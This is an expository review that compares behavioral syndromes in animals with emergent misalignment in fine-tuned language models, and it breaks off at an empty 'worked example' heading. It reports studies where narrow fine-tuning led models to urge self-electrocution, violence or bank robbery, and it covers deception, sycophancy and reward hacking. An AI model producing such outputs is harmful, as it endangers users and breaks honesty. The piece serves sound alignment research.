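# Adaptive and constraint explanations of correlated behavior in models trained by gradient descent

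## Correlated behaviors in animals and in trained models

Behaviors that serve different purposes often vary together. In the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta*, the females that are most aggressive toward territorial intruders are also the boldest, coming out of hiding soonest after a simulated attack. Something similar happens in language models. When researchers trained one to write code with security holes, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Biologists have two standard explanations for the spider's behavior. Either natural selection favored the combination (an adaptive explanation), or shared genes and physiology tie the behaviors together, so that neither can easily change alone (a constraint explanation). It is less clear what either explanation means for a trained model, where engineers specify the objective and every behavior depends on the same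 parameters.

### Behavioral syndromes

*Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) defines a behavioral syndrome as a suite of correlated behaviors that reflects consistent differences between individuals across two or more situations. The correlation is across individuals, so the syndrome belongs to the population, and each individual has a behavioral type, such as "bold and aggressive" or "shy and peaceable". The differences are consistent if the animals' rank order roughly holds, even if every animal becomes less aggressive when danger is near. *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality* (Han and Dingemanse, 2015) describes the link between aggressiveness and boldness as the most widely documented example.

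These correlations were interesting because some of the behaviors look plainly harmful. Behavioral ecologists had usually assumed that an animal can adjust each behavior separately to its situation. Yet streamside salamander larvae that are unusually active when no predator is around, a habit associated with faster growth, are also unusually active when there are signs of predatory sunfish, which eat active larvae. In one fishing spider, some females apparently attack every male they meet and so never mate. The researchers who documented this suggested that selection strongly favors voracious juveniles because food is scarce for them, and that the voracity persists into adulthood, when the females direct it at suitors. Sih and colleagues thought such cases pointed to mechanisms that selection has trouble separating. They also noted contrary evidence, including stickleback populations that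 differ in how their behaviors correlate.

### Training a language model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine which probabilities it returns. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write the model as f(X; θ), where X is the input and θ is the full set of parameters.

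Training needs a loss, a single number for how badly the model does on the training examples. For text, the usual loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

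θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure then repeats with another batch of examples. (Most laboratories use variants that rescale the steps, but the idea is the same.)

Pretraining starts from random parameters and runs this procedure over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the parameters of an existing model, which this literature calls the base, and continues on a much smaller set of chosen examples. It can also use rewards instead of examples. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many experiments freeze the original parameters and train only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Fine-tuning can be very short. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, or 43 steps.

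Each update is computed only from the training examples, but it changes parameters that the model also uses for other behaviors. Training on code can therefore alter what a model says about ethics, and the loss does not measure that change. A malicious answer to a question outside the training set does not raise the training loss, whereas a female fishing spider's attacks on males reduce her number of offspring, so selection can in principle act against them.

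### Emergent misalignment

A correlated shift is a change in one of a model's behaviors that results from training it on another. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in many other contexts. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered it by accident while working on another project, and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. When asked unrelated questions, the resulting model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity. It also answered no when asked whether it was aligned with human values.

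To measure how often this happened, the researchers had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because the answers to them were interesting, so 6% is the safer figure for how broad the effect was. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

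In a control experiment, the training requests presented the same kind of vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Betley's group concluded that the data must imply malicious intent to cause broad misalignment. This result may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, the insecure-code versions gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational versions gave 4.5 to 8.0%, so the educational versions were, if anything, more misaligned.

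Betley and colleagues later found the effect in models that had only been pretrained before being trained on insecure code. In these models, the effect depended heavily on the format of the conversation. When the speakers were labeled as a user and an assistant, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with under 3% for a model trained on secure code. When the speakers were labeled as two numbered users, the insecure-code model's rate fell to under 6%.

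Insecure code is only one of many kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and each subject produced it. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers had the same effect. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the erosion of safety training cannot fully explain it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) recounts that other groups have since produced it with reward hacking, where a model earns its score by exploiting flaws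 in the grading. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that found it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, in one case with the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

The effect is far from universal, though. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its two versions differed by a statistically significant amount. Two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this criterion with both random seeds. One of them was DeepSeek-V3.1. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", its secure version finished with "end the friendship", and its insecure version described tracking the person down with a gun.

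Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found large shifts in several models well below that size, and no clear relation to size among the eight they tested. The two results may not conflict, because most of the 13 datasets in the later study contain bad advice or other bad answers rather than code. Its insecure-code fine-tunes averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, so insecure code seems to be a weak trigger in smaller open models.

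Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination, on prompts outside the training domain. They expressed each shift as a fraction of how much worse the behavior could have become. Averaged over behaviors and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suspect that the adapter had limited reach in Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, so the small shift may be an artifact of the method. Control models, nearly all trained on good answers to the same prompts, averaged −0.023, against 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers. This is good evidence that the content of the answers matters, not just fine-tuning itself. It is less clear how deep the change goes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of aligned examples seemed to erase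 it almost at once, and suggests that surface features of the data account for part of what researchers have measured.

### A pattern across individuals and a change in one model

Researchers found the spiders' syndrome by comparing many individuals. They found emergent misalignment by training a model on insecure code and comparing it with the original model, or with a twin trained on harmless data. Neither kind of result implies the other. Suppose companies that train hard against insults also train hard against dangerous instructions. The two behaviors would then correlate across released models, even if training a model against insults didn't change how it handled dangerous instructions. Conversely, training might always move two behaviors together in a single model, but if every company corrected one of them before release, a survey of released models would show no correlation.

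Han and Dingemanse split the raw correlation between two behaviors in animals into two parts. The among-individual part relates each animal's average on one behavior to its average on the other, and the within-individual part relates changes in the two behaviors within the same animal. Only the among-individual part is a behavioral syndrome. Separating the two parts requires repeated measurements of the same animals, as *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* explains.

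A correlated shift in a model only loosely resembles the within-individual part of a behavioral correlation in animals. An animal that grows bolder and more aggressive when short of protein keeps the same genes, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. A closer parallel is what geneticists call a correlated response, in which selection on one trait also changes a second trait that is genetically correlated with it.

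In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 318 people questionnaires and tasks covering narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism, empathy and deception. They then fine-tuned language models on as few as 36 questionnaire items and reported that the resulting changes closely mirrored the human profiles. This resemblance is between a pattern of differences among people and a change that training produced in a model, two kinds of finding that are easy to confuse.

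Looking for a syndrome in the strict sense requires a population of models, and at least three kinds could serve. The narrowest consists of repeated runs of one fine-tune with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the examples. Such runs can differ, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, where Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant effect with one seed but not with the other. A wider population consists of separate fine-tunes of one base model, each on its own data. The widest consists of whole models and model families from different developers. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses factor analysis, the standard tool of personality psychology, to reduce the behavior in 345,667 recorded runs from 80 such models to a few dimensions. This approach comes closest to how biologists study animals.

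The difficulty is independence, especially among fine-tunes of one base model. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent only if their training began from separate random parameters, so two fine-tunes of the same base cannot be independent. Their statistical tests detect shared origins from the weights alone. The tests identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and still worked on a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

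Models fine-tuned from the same base model can also inherit the components that produce their misbehavior. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model three times, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, by how far each pushed the model toward misaligned answers. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Replacing the top five heads' output with that of the base model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. These rates rest on nine prompts, and the example answers used to find the heads all came from the medical model, which may exaggerate how much the fine-tunes share. Still, if two behaviors move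 together in three fine-tunes of one base model, the results are closer to a single repeated observation than to independent evidence.

The same caution applies to the closest thing to a population study of emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tunes, and measured how eight bad behaviors correlated across them. A single dimension accounted for 77.5% of the variation. All eight behaviors increased along it, though deception and help with weapons of mass destruction followed it less closely than the rest. They had first subtracted each dataset's average, so the remaining variation was mostly between models given the same data. The models also kept roughly the same ranking from dataset to dataset, so the effective sample is nearer to eight than to 104, and the eight models come from only four families. The analysis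 supports the conclusion that a model that shifts a lot on one bad behavior tends to shift a lot on most of the others. This is a syndrome of a sort, though the correlated traits are susceptibilities to training rather than behaviors.

Comparing families does not fully solve the problem, since models descend from one another. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree from similarities in how models respond, and the tree largely matches known lineages, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. Biologists can correct statistically for shared ancestry when they compare species, as one study of exploration in 61 parrot species did. A further complication, absent in parrots, is that two models can start from separate random parameters and still learn from much the same text. Zhu and colleagues would count these models as independent, even though any association between behaviors in that text could appear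 in both.

Most of the evidence on trained models therefore concerns correlated shifts, which have three candidate explanations. The adaptive explanation is that the behaviors go together because training favored the combination. The constraint explanation is that they share a mechanism, in this case parameters, which makes it hard to change one alone. The data-structure explanation is that the behaviors, or surface features of them, occur together in the training data.

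## What biologists mean by adaptive and constraint explanations

Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioural syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, take the constraint and adaptive explanations from a 2005 stickleback paper by the behavioral ecologist Alison Bell. Under the constraint explanation, a behavioral syndrome (a set of correlated behaviors) comes from pleiotropy (one gene affecting several traits), from genes so close together on a chromosome that animals nearly always inherit them together, or from other shared physiology, such as a hormone. Under the adaptive explanation, separate genes control the behaviors, and past selection for certain combinations of behaviors has made particular versions of those genes occur together more often than expected by chance. Geneticists call this selection-induced linkage disequilibrium.

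"Adaptive" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. A correlation that comes from pleiotropy may be good for the animals, and selection may even have favored the pleiotropic gene, but the correlation still counts as a constraint because it would persist if it stopped being useful. It is therefore a mistake to assume that a correlation exists because it is useful. Gould and Lewontin's 1979 "spandrels" essay is the best-known warning against treating every trait as an adaptation, and *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation* (Conner, Karoly and colleagues, 2011) dates the modern interest in constraints to that essay.

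### How each mechanism links two behaviors

Two small examples show the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each animal carries one copy of each gene, inherited from one parent or the other, and each gene has two equally common versions.

As an example of pleiotropy, suppose gene H controls a hormone, and its high version adds one unit of boldness and one unit of aggressiveness. The high version of gene B adds only one unit of boldness. If animals inherit the two genes independently, the genetic correlation between the behaviors (the correlation between their inherited parts) is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Any animal with the high version of H gets both effects, regardless of its parents. A breeder can still get bold, peaceable animals by choosing the low version of H and the high version of B, but these animals lack the boldness that the high version of H would have added.

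For linkage disequilibrium, let gene A affect only aggressiveness and gene B only boldness, and put them on different chromosomes. Predators then kill every animal whose two behaviors don't match. The survivors are bold and aggressive (AB) or shy and peaceable (ab), in equal numbers. The correlation is now 1, although neither gene affects both behaviors. The usual measure of the association is

D = P(AB) − P(A) P(B)

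which is the share of animals with both versions minus the share expected by chance. Here it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

Now the predators leave and the survivors mate at random. Half of the pairs consist of one AB and one ab parent. A quarter of their young are aggressive but shy, and another quarter are bold but peaceable. Across all pairs, the share of AB animals falls from 1/2 to 3/8, D falls to 0.125, and the correlation falls to 0.5. In general, after t generations,

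D_t = D_0 (1 − c)^t

where c is the chance that an animal gets its two genes from different parents. For genes on different chromosomes c is 0.5, so the association halves every generation. For close neighbors with c = 0.01, halving takes about 69 generations. This is why biologists put tight linkage on the constraint side. As Conner and colleagues note, genes that rarely separate behave over evolutionary time much like a single pleiotropic gene.

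Linkage disequilibrium between unlinked genes therefore lasts only if something keeps rebuilding it. The usual candidate is correlational selection, in which the value of one trait depends on another. Svensson et al. (2021) describe the standard way to measure it, a regression of fitness w on two traits z₁ and z₂:

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ½γ₁₁z₁² + ½γ₂₂z₂² + γ₁₂z₁z₂ + ε

The β terms are the selection gradients, which measure how strongly fitness rises with each trait when the other stays fixed. The squared terms capture selection for or against extreme values, and ε is the error term. The γ₁₂ term measures correlational selection. If it is positive, animals that are high on both traits or low on both have higher fitness than the separate effects of the two traits would predict.

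In the classic example, striped garter snakes had higher fitness if they fled from predators in a straight line, while blotched ones did better if they repeatedly reversed direction. Color pattern and flight behavior were also genetically correlated, as the adaptive explanation predicts, but this correlation alone does not rule out a pleiotropic gene that happens to produce the right combinations.

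### Where the predictions differ

Random mating should separate the two explanations most cleanly. If experimenters remove selection and pair animals without regard to behavior, a correlation due to linkage disequilibrium between unlinked genes should halve each generation, while a pleiotropic one should stay where it is. The best demonstration is in a plant. Genome Biology's *Radish correlations and constraints* (2002) describes how Jeffrey Conner took six floral traits of wild radish through nine generations of random mating. Two of these traits, the length of the filaments that hold up the pollen and the length of the flower's tube, had a genetic correlation of 0.85. Nine halvings would have cut it to less than 0.002. In two large replicate populations it did not change, so the cause must be pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage. (Gradient descent involves no mating, so this test does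 not carry over directly to trained models.)

The two explanations also make different predictions about populations in different environments. A correlation produced by shared genes should be similar in all of them, while one produced by local selection should be strong where selection favors the combination and weak or absent elsewhere. This comparison is informative only if selection differed between the populations, because the same selection everywhere would produce the same correlation everywhere. A pleiotropic correlation can also be missing from a population whose physiology hasn't changed. In the hormone example, once every animal in a population has the same version of H, only B still varies, and boldness no longer correlates with aggressiveness.

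A third test is to select artificially against the correlation. *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints* (Dochtermann and Dingemanse, 2013) suggests breeding from very aggressive but very shy individuals in a species where boldness and aggressiveness go together. The population should be able to produce this combination if linkage disequilibrium is the main cause of the correlation, but the behaviors should be difficult to separate if the cause is pleiotropy.

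### Sticklebacks

Bell's 2005 study compared threespine sticklebacks from two populations that faced different levels of predation. It measured boldness as the time a fish spent eating when a predator threatened, and aggressiveness as how much it approached and attacked another stickleback. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Behavioral Syndromes*, Bell reports a correlation between the two of 0.52 among 29 fish from the Navarro population and 0.13, indistinguishable from zero, among 42 from Putah. A breeding study showed the same contrast in the genetic correlations. Selection seems to have produced this correlation, called a behavioral syndrome, in one population but not the other.

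However, the evidence is weaker than it first seems. A significant correlation in one sample and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the two correlations differ, and a standard test of the difference between 0.52 and 0.13 at these sample sizes gives a p-value of about 0.08. Royauté and colleagues also note in the preprint of their cricket study that the confidence intervals for the genetic estimates overlap.

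A later experiment tested the effect of predation directly. The correlation between boldness and aggressiveness was 0.13 among 136 sticklebacks before they met predators and 0.46 among the 60 measured afterward. Control fish showed no correlation at either time. Bell attributes the change partly to selection, since some types of fish were more likely to survive, and partly to plasticity, since the survivors had become less aggressive. So predation can produce this syndrome within a single generation. This doesn't establish that the survivors' offspring would inherit it, and the part due to plasticity need not be inherited.

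Predation does not always have this effect. *An experimental test of the effect of predation upon behaviour* describes an experiment on hybrids of two stickleback species, in which some members of each family were reared with trout and others without. Trout predation had little effect on behavior and did not strengthen the correlations between traits.

### Crickets

The most thorough test for behavior favors constraint. Royauté and colleagues collected about 50 female field crickets (*Gryllus integer*) from each of four sites in California, Arizona and New Mexico, then bred their descendants in the laboratory and tested 946 crickets over three generations. Each cricket went through three trials, which gave seven measures of how soon it left a shelter, how it explored an open arena, and how it moved on paper soaked in diluted gecko droppings. Because the researchers knew how the crickets were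 related, they could estimate each population's G matrix, the table of genetic variances and covariances among its traits.

Three results supported the constraint explanation. First, most of the genetic variation in all four populations fell along the same three dimensions, including one on which active crickets left their shelter sooner and were more likely to ignore signs of a predator. Second, the populations' average behaviors had diverged mainly along one of these shared dimensions, as expected if behavior could change most easily in that direction. The alignment between that dimension and the direction of divergence was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Third, the average genetic correlation did not decay under random mating. It was 0.36 in the second laboratory generation and 0.38 in the third, when it should have fallen to 0.18 if linkage disequilibrium had caused it.

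The first result is weaker than the summary suggests. The analysis found no good evidence that the four populations differed, but it could have missed moderate differences because it had only about 240 crickets per population for seven measures. The study also compared the populations more directly, using each one's main axis of genetic variation, which is the combination of behaviors along which its members differ most genetically. Under a strict constraint, these axes should point in nearly the same direction in every population. Two of the six pairs of populations were clearly aligned, with values of 0.89 and 0.77. The other four pairs had values from 0.23 to 0.59, which the study could not distinguish from chance.

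The alternative is that all four populations had experienced the same selection. Royauté and colleagues think this unlikely, since some sites are more than 1,500 km apart and differ in climate, predators and parasites. They add that similar selection should have made neighboring populations the most alike, but they were not. This finding also counts against a fully conserved genetic architecture, which should have made the neighbors alike too.

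The random-mating result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on any assumption about past environments. But its statistical support was only moderate by the study's own scale, and the researchers had no replicate lines, so they call it inconclusive on its own. The cricket evidence supports constraint as the better explanation for this species, but it does not show that the syndrome is fixed.

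### Pulling correlated traits apart

Selecting on one behavior and measuring how the others change is easier than selecting against a correlation, but it does less to distinguish the explanations. Oswald, Singer and Robison (2013), in *The Quantitative Genetic Architecture of the Bold-Shy Continuum in Zebrafish, Danio rerio*, bred one line of zebrafish from the five males and five females that spent the most time at the front of the tank, near the observer, and another from the ten that spent the least. Within two generations, the front-of-tank line also swam higher and fed sooner, and a second run of the experiment gave the same result. This is good evidence that the behaviors are genetically correlated, but weaker evidence about why, because linkage disequilibrium would also change the other behaviors for the first generation or two, before recombination broke it down.

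Selection against a correlation is more demanding, but traits usually still respond to it. Conner and colleagues list ten earlier experiments of this kind, and in eight of them the traits evolved against their correlation. One of the eight used the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. Its wing eyespots are repeats of a single pattern element and share a developmental process, so they seemed a good candidate for a constraint. Under selection, the eyespots nevertheless showed great potential to change independently. The researchers concluded that natural selection had shaped the variety of wing patterns across species more than any internal limit had.

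The result did not hold for every feature of these patterns. Conner and colleagues count a later eyespot experiment as one of the two exceptions. An overlapping team, Allen, Beldade and colleagues, reported it in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*.

The eight successes were probably not all cases of linkage disequilibrium. In the wild radish, the correlation of 0.85 had already survived nine generations of random mating, so pleiotropy or very tight linkage was almost certainly the cause. Conner's group then selected for filaments that were long relative to the tube in two lines and short relative to it in two others, and kept two more lines as controls. They measured 4,970 plants in all. In one replicate, the difference between the two lengths shifted by six standard deviations relative to controls in nine generations. At that rate, the radishes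 would match the most extreme species in their family in under 100 generations. The selected plants reached the new combination without a consistent decline in the genetic correlation.

The fact that selection can separate two traits is therefore weak evidence against a constraint. How quickly they separate is more informative, and the radishes changed much more slowly than they would have if the traits had been uncorrelated.

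Dogs offer a similar case over a longer period, but without the controls. Domestication seems to have made animals more sociable and playful and less fearful and aggressive, and a common view is that these behaviors changed together because they share a physiological basis. The Swedish Kennel Club runs a standard behavior test for dogs that includes a stranger's greeting, a tug-of-war and several staged threats. The results for 76,158 dogs cover seven ancient breeds, which originated more than 500 years ago, and 71 modern breeds, mostly products of intensive breeding over the past 200 years. Within ancient breeds, the more sociable and playful dogs tended to be less fearful and aggressive. Within modern breeds, this correlation was close to zero. Correlations within each group of behaviors, such as between different measures of aggression, appeared in both ancient and modern breeds.

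A comparison of breed averages showed the same pattern. Among ancient breeds, 15 of 17 correlations had the sign that the common view predicts, compared with 8 of 17 among modern breeds, about the number expected by chance.

Some traits in the domestication package thus seem to have stopped varying together under selection for breed-specific traits, which is evidence against a rigid constraint. It is less clear that linkage disequilibrium had kept them correlated before. These are correlations in observed behavior, seven ancient breeds is a small sample, and selection may have maintained the old combination in those breeds. Intensive breeding could also have removed the variation in pleiotropic genes, as in the hormone example.

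### Absolute and relative constraint

The radish and dog examples suggest that "constraint" covers two different situations. Under an absolute constraint, a population cannot reach some combination of traits, however strong the selection. Under a relative constraint, it can reach the combination, but more slowly or by a less direct route.

The difference is easy to calculate for two traits. Suppose both have a genetic variance of 1 and their genetic correlation is r. If a breeder wants to raise one and lower the other by the same amount, the genetic variance available in that direction is 1 − r. This is 1 when the traits are uncorrelated and 0.15 when r = 0.85, which makes the change slow but still possible. The variance falls to zero only when r = 1, and the constraint is then absolute.

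With three or more traits, a constraint can be absolute even if no single correlation is close to 1. For example, if two uncorrelated traits have equal variance and a third trait's inherited value is their sum, the third correlates at only about 0.71 with each of the others, yet selection cannot raise it while both of them stay fixed. Geneticists therefore work with the whole G matrix instead of looking at correlations one pair at a time. The equation for a correlated response in the next section also uses the whole matrix.

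Autonomy measures relative constraint as the share of a trait's possible response to selection that remains when correlated traits must stay fixed. For one of two traits with genetic correlation r, it equals 1 − r², because a fraction r² of the trait's genetic variation moves with the other trait and is unavailable. A correlation of 0.5 leaves an autonomy of 0.75. For a whole G matrix, researchers average autonomy over all the directions in which selection might act. An average of 1 means that the traits can evolve independently, and an average of 0 means that at least one direction has no genetic variation.

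Dochtermann and Dingemanse applied this measure to published data. From about 900 articles, they obtained 35 matrices of genetic correlations or covariances among behaviors. These came from 15 studies of animals including birds, fish, insects and mammals. Small samples produce spurious correlations, which make autonomy look too low, so they corrected for this by simulating data with no true correlation. For Bell's Navarro sticklebacks, for example, the correction raised the estimate from 0.455 to 0.485. Average autonomy over all studies was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08, meaning that genetic correlations among behaviors reduced the capacity to respond to selection by about 33%.

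They compared this with autonomies of 0.87 for traits of body form and 0.82 for life-history traits, such as growth and reproduction. Those two figures are rougher because they come from average correlations in an older review, not from real matrices. So the claim that behavior is more constrained than body form is less certain than the 33% figure.

The estimate also doesn't show what causes the correlations. The 33% loss should persist for a long time if the cause is pleiotropy, but if it is linkage disequilibrium, much of the loss would disappear within a few generations once selection changed. Dochtermann and Dingemanse therefore call the constraints potential, and say that selection experiments are needed to distinguish the two mechanisms. The constraint probably does last in the crickets, because random mating left their correlations intact. Autonomy in the four populations ranged from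 0.47 to 0.61.

### Correlations that animals do not inherit

Both explanations concern genetic correlations, but most field studies observe only behavior. Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2020), in *Non-consumptive effects of predation*, give the standard formula that connects the two:

r_P = r_G √(h²_A h²_B) + r_R √((1 − h²_A)(1 − h²_B))

Here r_P is the observed correlation between behaviors A and B, r_G is the genetic correlation, and r_R is the residual correlation, which covers all non-genetic sources. The heritabilities h²_A and h²_B are the shares of variation in A and B that come from genes.

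If both heritabilities are 0.3, the formula reduces to r_P = 0.3 r_G + 0.7 r_R. An observed correlation of 0.35 could then come entirely from a residual correlation of 0.5, with no genetic correlation. Much of the residual part may come from reversible changes within individuals, which repeated measurements can remove. The rest includes lasting effects of an animal's upbringing, which only data on relatives can separate from genetic effects.

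In Wales, behaviors related to predation correlated more tightly in six stickleback populations that had lived with predatory fish than in six that had not, which fits the adaptive explanation. Dingemanse and colleagues bred 84 families from two Welsh populations, one with a history of predation and one without, and divided each clutch between two treatments. In the high-risk treatment, the young fish repeatedly saw a live perch, smelled perch water and fled from a model perch. In the low-risk treatment, the researchers used a stone, ordinary water and a metal rod instead.

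The genetic correlations were no stronger in the high-risk fish in either population, so perceiving danger was probably not enough to tighten them. The researchers suggest that the tighter correlations in the wild may come from the residual part. For example, some fish in a shoal may be more exposed than others and adjust several behaviors together. A difference in correlations between populations is therefore not always evidence of genetic adaptation, and a match is not always evidence of constraint.

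### Whether the two explanations are rivals

Even with good genetic data, biologists may not be able to attribute a syndrome to a single cause, because part of a genetic correlation may come from pleiotropy and part from linkage disequilibrium. Royauté and colleagues point out in a preprint that the two could cancel out, so that the observed correlation would be zero even though both were present.

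Adaptive and constraint explanations can also be answers to different questions. Biologists often separate how a trait works from why selection favored it, a distinction that goes back to the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. Royauté and colleagues note that on this view pleiotropy explains the mechanism behind a combination of traits but leaves open whether the combination is useful. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether the G matrix lines up with the selection gradients, and a syndrome that passed this check could still be pleiotropic.

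Quantitative geneticists treat pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium as competing explanations of a correlation because they ask what maintains it now. A correlation due to linkage disequilibrium lasts only if selection keeps renewing it, while one due to pleiotropy persists without selection. The two explanations therefore differ on what would happen if selection stopped. They compete much less as accounts of how the correlation first arose, since past selection may have helped shape the pleiotropy itself.

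## How a correlated response is calculated in breeding and in gradient descent

A breeder who knows the G matrix and the strength of selection on each trait can calculate how much every trait will change, including traits that nobody selected for. Nearly the same calculation works for a network trained by gradient descent, with gradient overlap in place of genetic covariance. Gradient overlap is the dot product of two behaviors' gradients with respect to the parameters, and it determines how much a small training step on one behavior changes the other.

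### Lande's equation

Breeders can predict how a single trait will respond to selection from its heritability, h², and the amount S by which the chosen parents' average exceeds the population's. Their offspring will average h²S above the population. With a heritability of 0.3, parents 10 cm taller than average have offspring 3 cm taller than average. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives an equivalent formula that evolutionary biologists prefer, in which the change equals the trait's genetic variance times its selection gradient.

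The version for several traits is Lande's equation, after the geneticist Russell Lande:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in the trait means over one generation, G is the G matrix, and β is the list of selection gradients. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines a selection gradient as the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness against the trait's mean. For two traits, the equation expands to

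Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

A trait's direct response is its own genetic variance times its own selection gradient (G₁₁β₁ for trait 1). Its indirect response is the sum of the terms from selection on other traits. If trait 2 has no effect on fitness (β₂ = 0), it still changes by G₂₁β₁. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses this method to separate direct and indirect responses to pollinators in the plant *Brassica rapa*.

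*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives Lande's equation from the older Price's equation, which splits the change in a trait's mean into the covariance between the trait and relative fitness and a term for any average difference between parents and offspring. If offspring resemble their parents on average, only the covariance remains. If fitness is also close to linear in the traits, a trait's covariance with fitness equals its variance times the slope of fitness on that trait, plus its covariance with each other trait times the slope of fitness on that other trait. Lande's equation is this sum with genetic variances and covariances in place of total ones, because only the inherited part reaches the next generation.

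The prediction can be wrong if it leaves out a correlated trait. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, traits in nature often fail to change as predicted, or change in the opposite direction, because they are correlated with unmeasured traits.

### The counterpart in gradient descent

For a network, treat a behavior as a number b(θ) that depends on the parameters, such as the log-probability of a malicious answer to a fixed set of questions. When the steps are very small, gradient descent moves the parameters at the rate dθ/dt = −∇L. By the chain rule, the behavior changes at the rate

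db/dt = ∇b · dθ/dt = −∇b · ∇L

which is minus the dot product of its own gradient and the loss gradient. The behavior increases if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, and does not change if they are perpendicular. A 2022 forum post on Price's equation for neural networks derived this result and identified it as the counterpart of the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness.

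To get the form of Lande's equation, suppose that the loss depends on the parameters only through a list of behaviors. Let the pressure on behavior j be p_j = −∂L/∂b_j, meaning how strongly the objective favors more of that behavior when the others stay fixed. The loss gradient is then a sum of the behaviors' gradients, each weighted by −p_j, and substituting it gives

db_i/dt = Σ_j K_ij p_j, where K_ij = ∇b_i · ∇b_j

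or db/dt = Kp for short. The overlap matrix K takes the place of G, and the pressure p takes the place of the selection gradient. For one real training step, the change is approximately the learning rate times Kp.

The entries of K depend on how researchers measure a behavior, just as G depends on the units of the traits. Suppose one parameter equals the log-odds of a malicious answer. If researchers measure the behavior in log-odds, its gradient is always 1. If they measure it as a probability P, the gradient is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when P is 0.01. The behavior's overlap with itself is the square of this gradient, so it is more than 600 times smaller when P is 0.01 than when P is 0.5. When malicious answers are rare, their count may therefore barely change while their log-odds rise steadily.

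Machine-learning theorists know the overlap matrix as the neural tangent kernel. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define it for two inputs ξ and ξ′ as

K(ξ, ξ′) = ∇f(ξ; θ₀) · ∇f(ξ′; θ₀)

where f is the model's output and θ₀ is the set of parameters before training. It is the same matrix as above if each "behavior" is the model's output on one input. A training step on example ξ_t changes the output on any other input ξ by about

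−η χ_t K(ξ, ξ_t)

where χ_t is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on the training example, so −χ_t is the pressure. The theory began with infinitely wide networks, in which the kernel stays constant throughout training. One measurement at the start would then be enough to predict the whole run.

### A worked example

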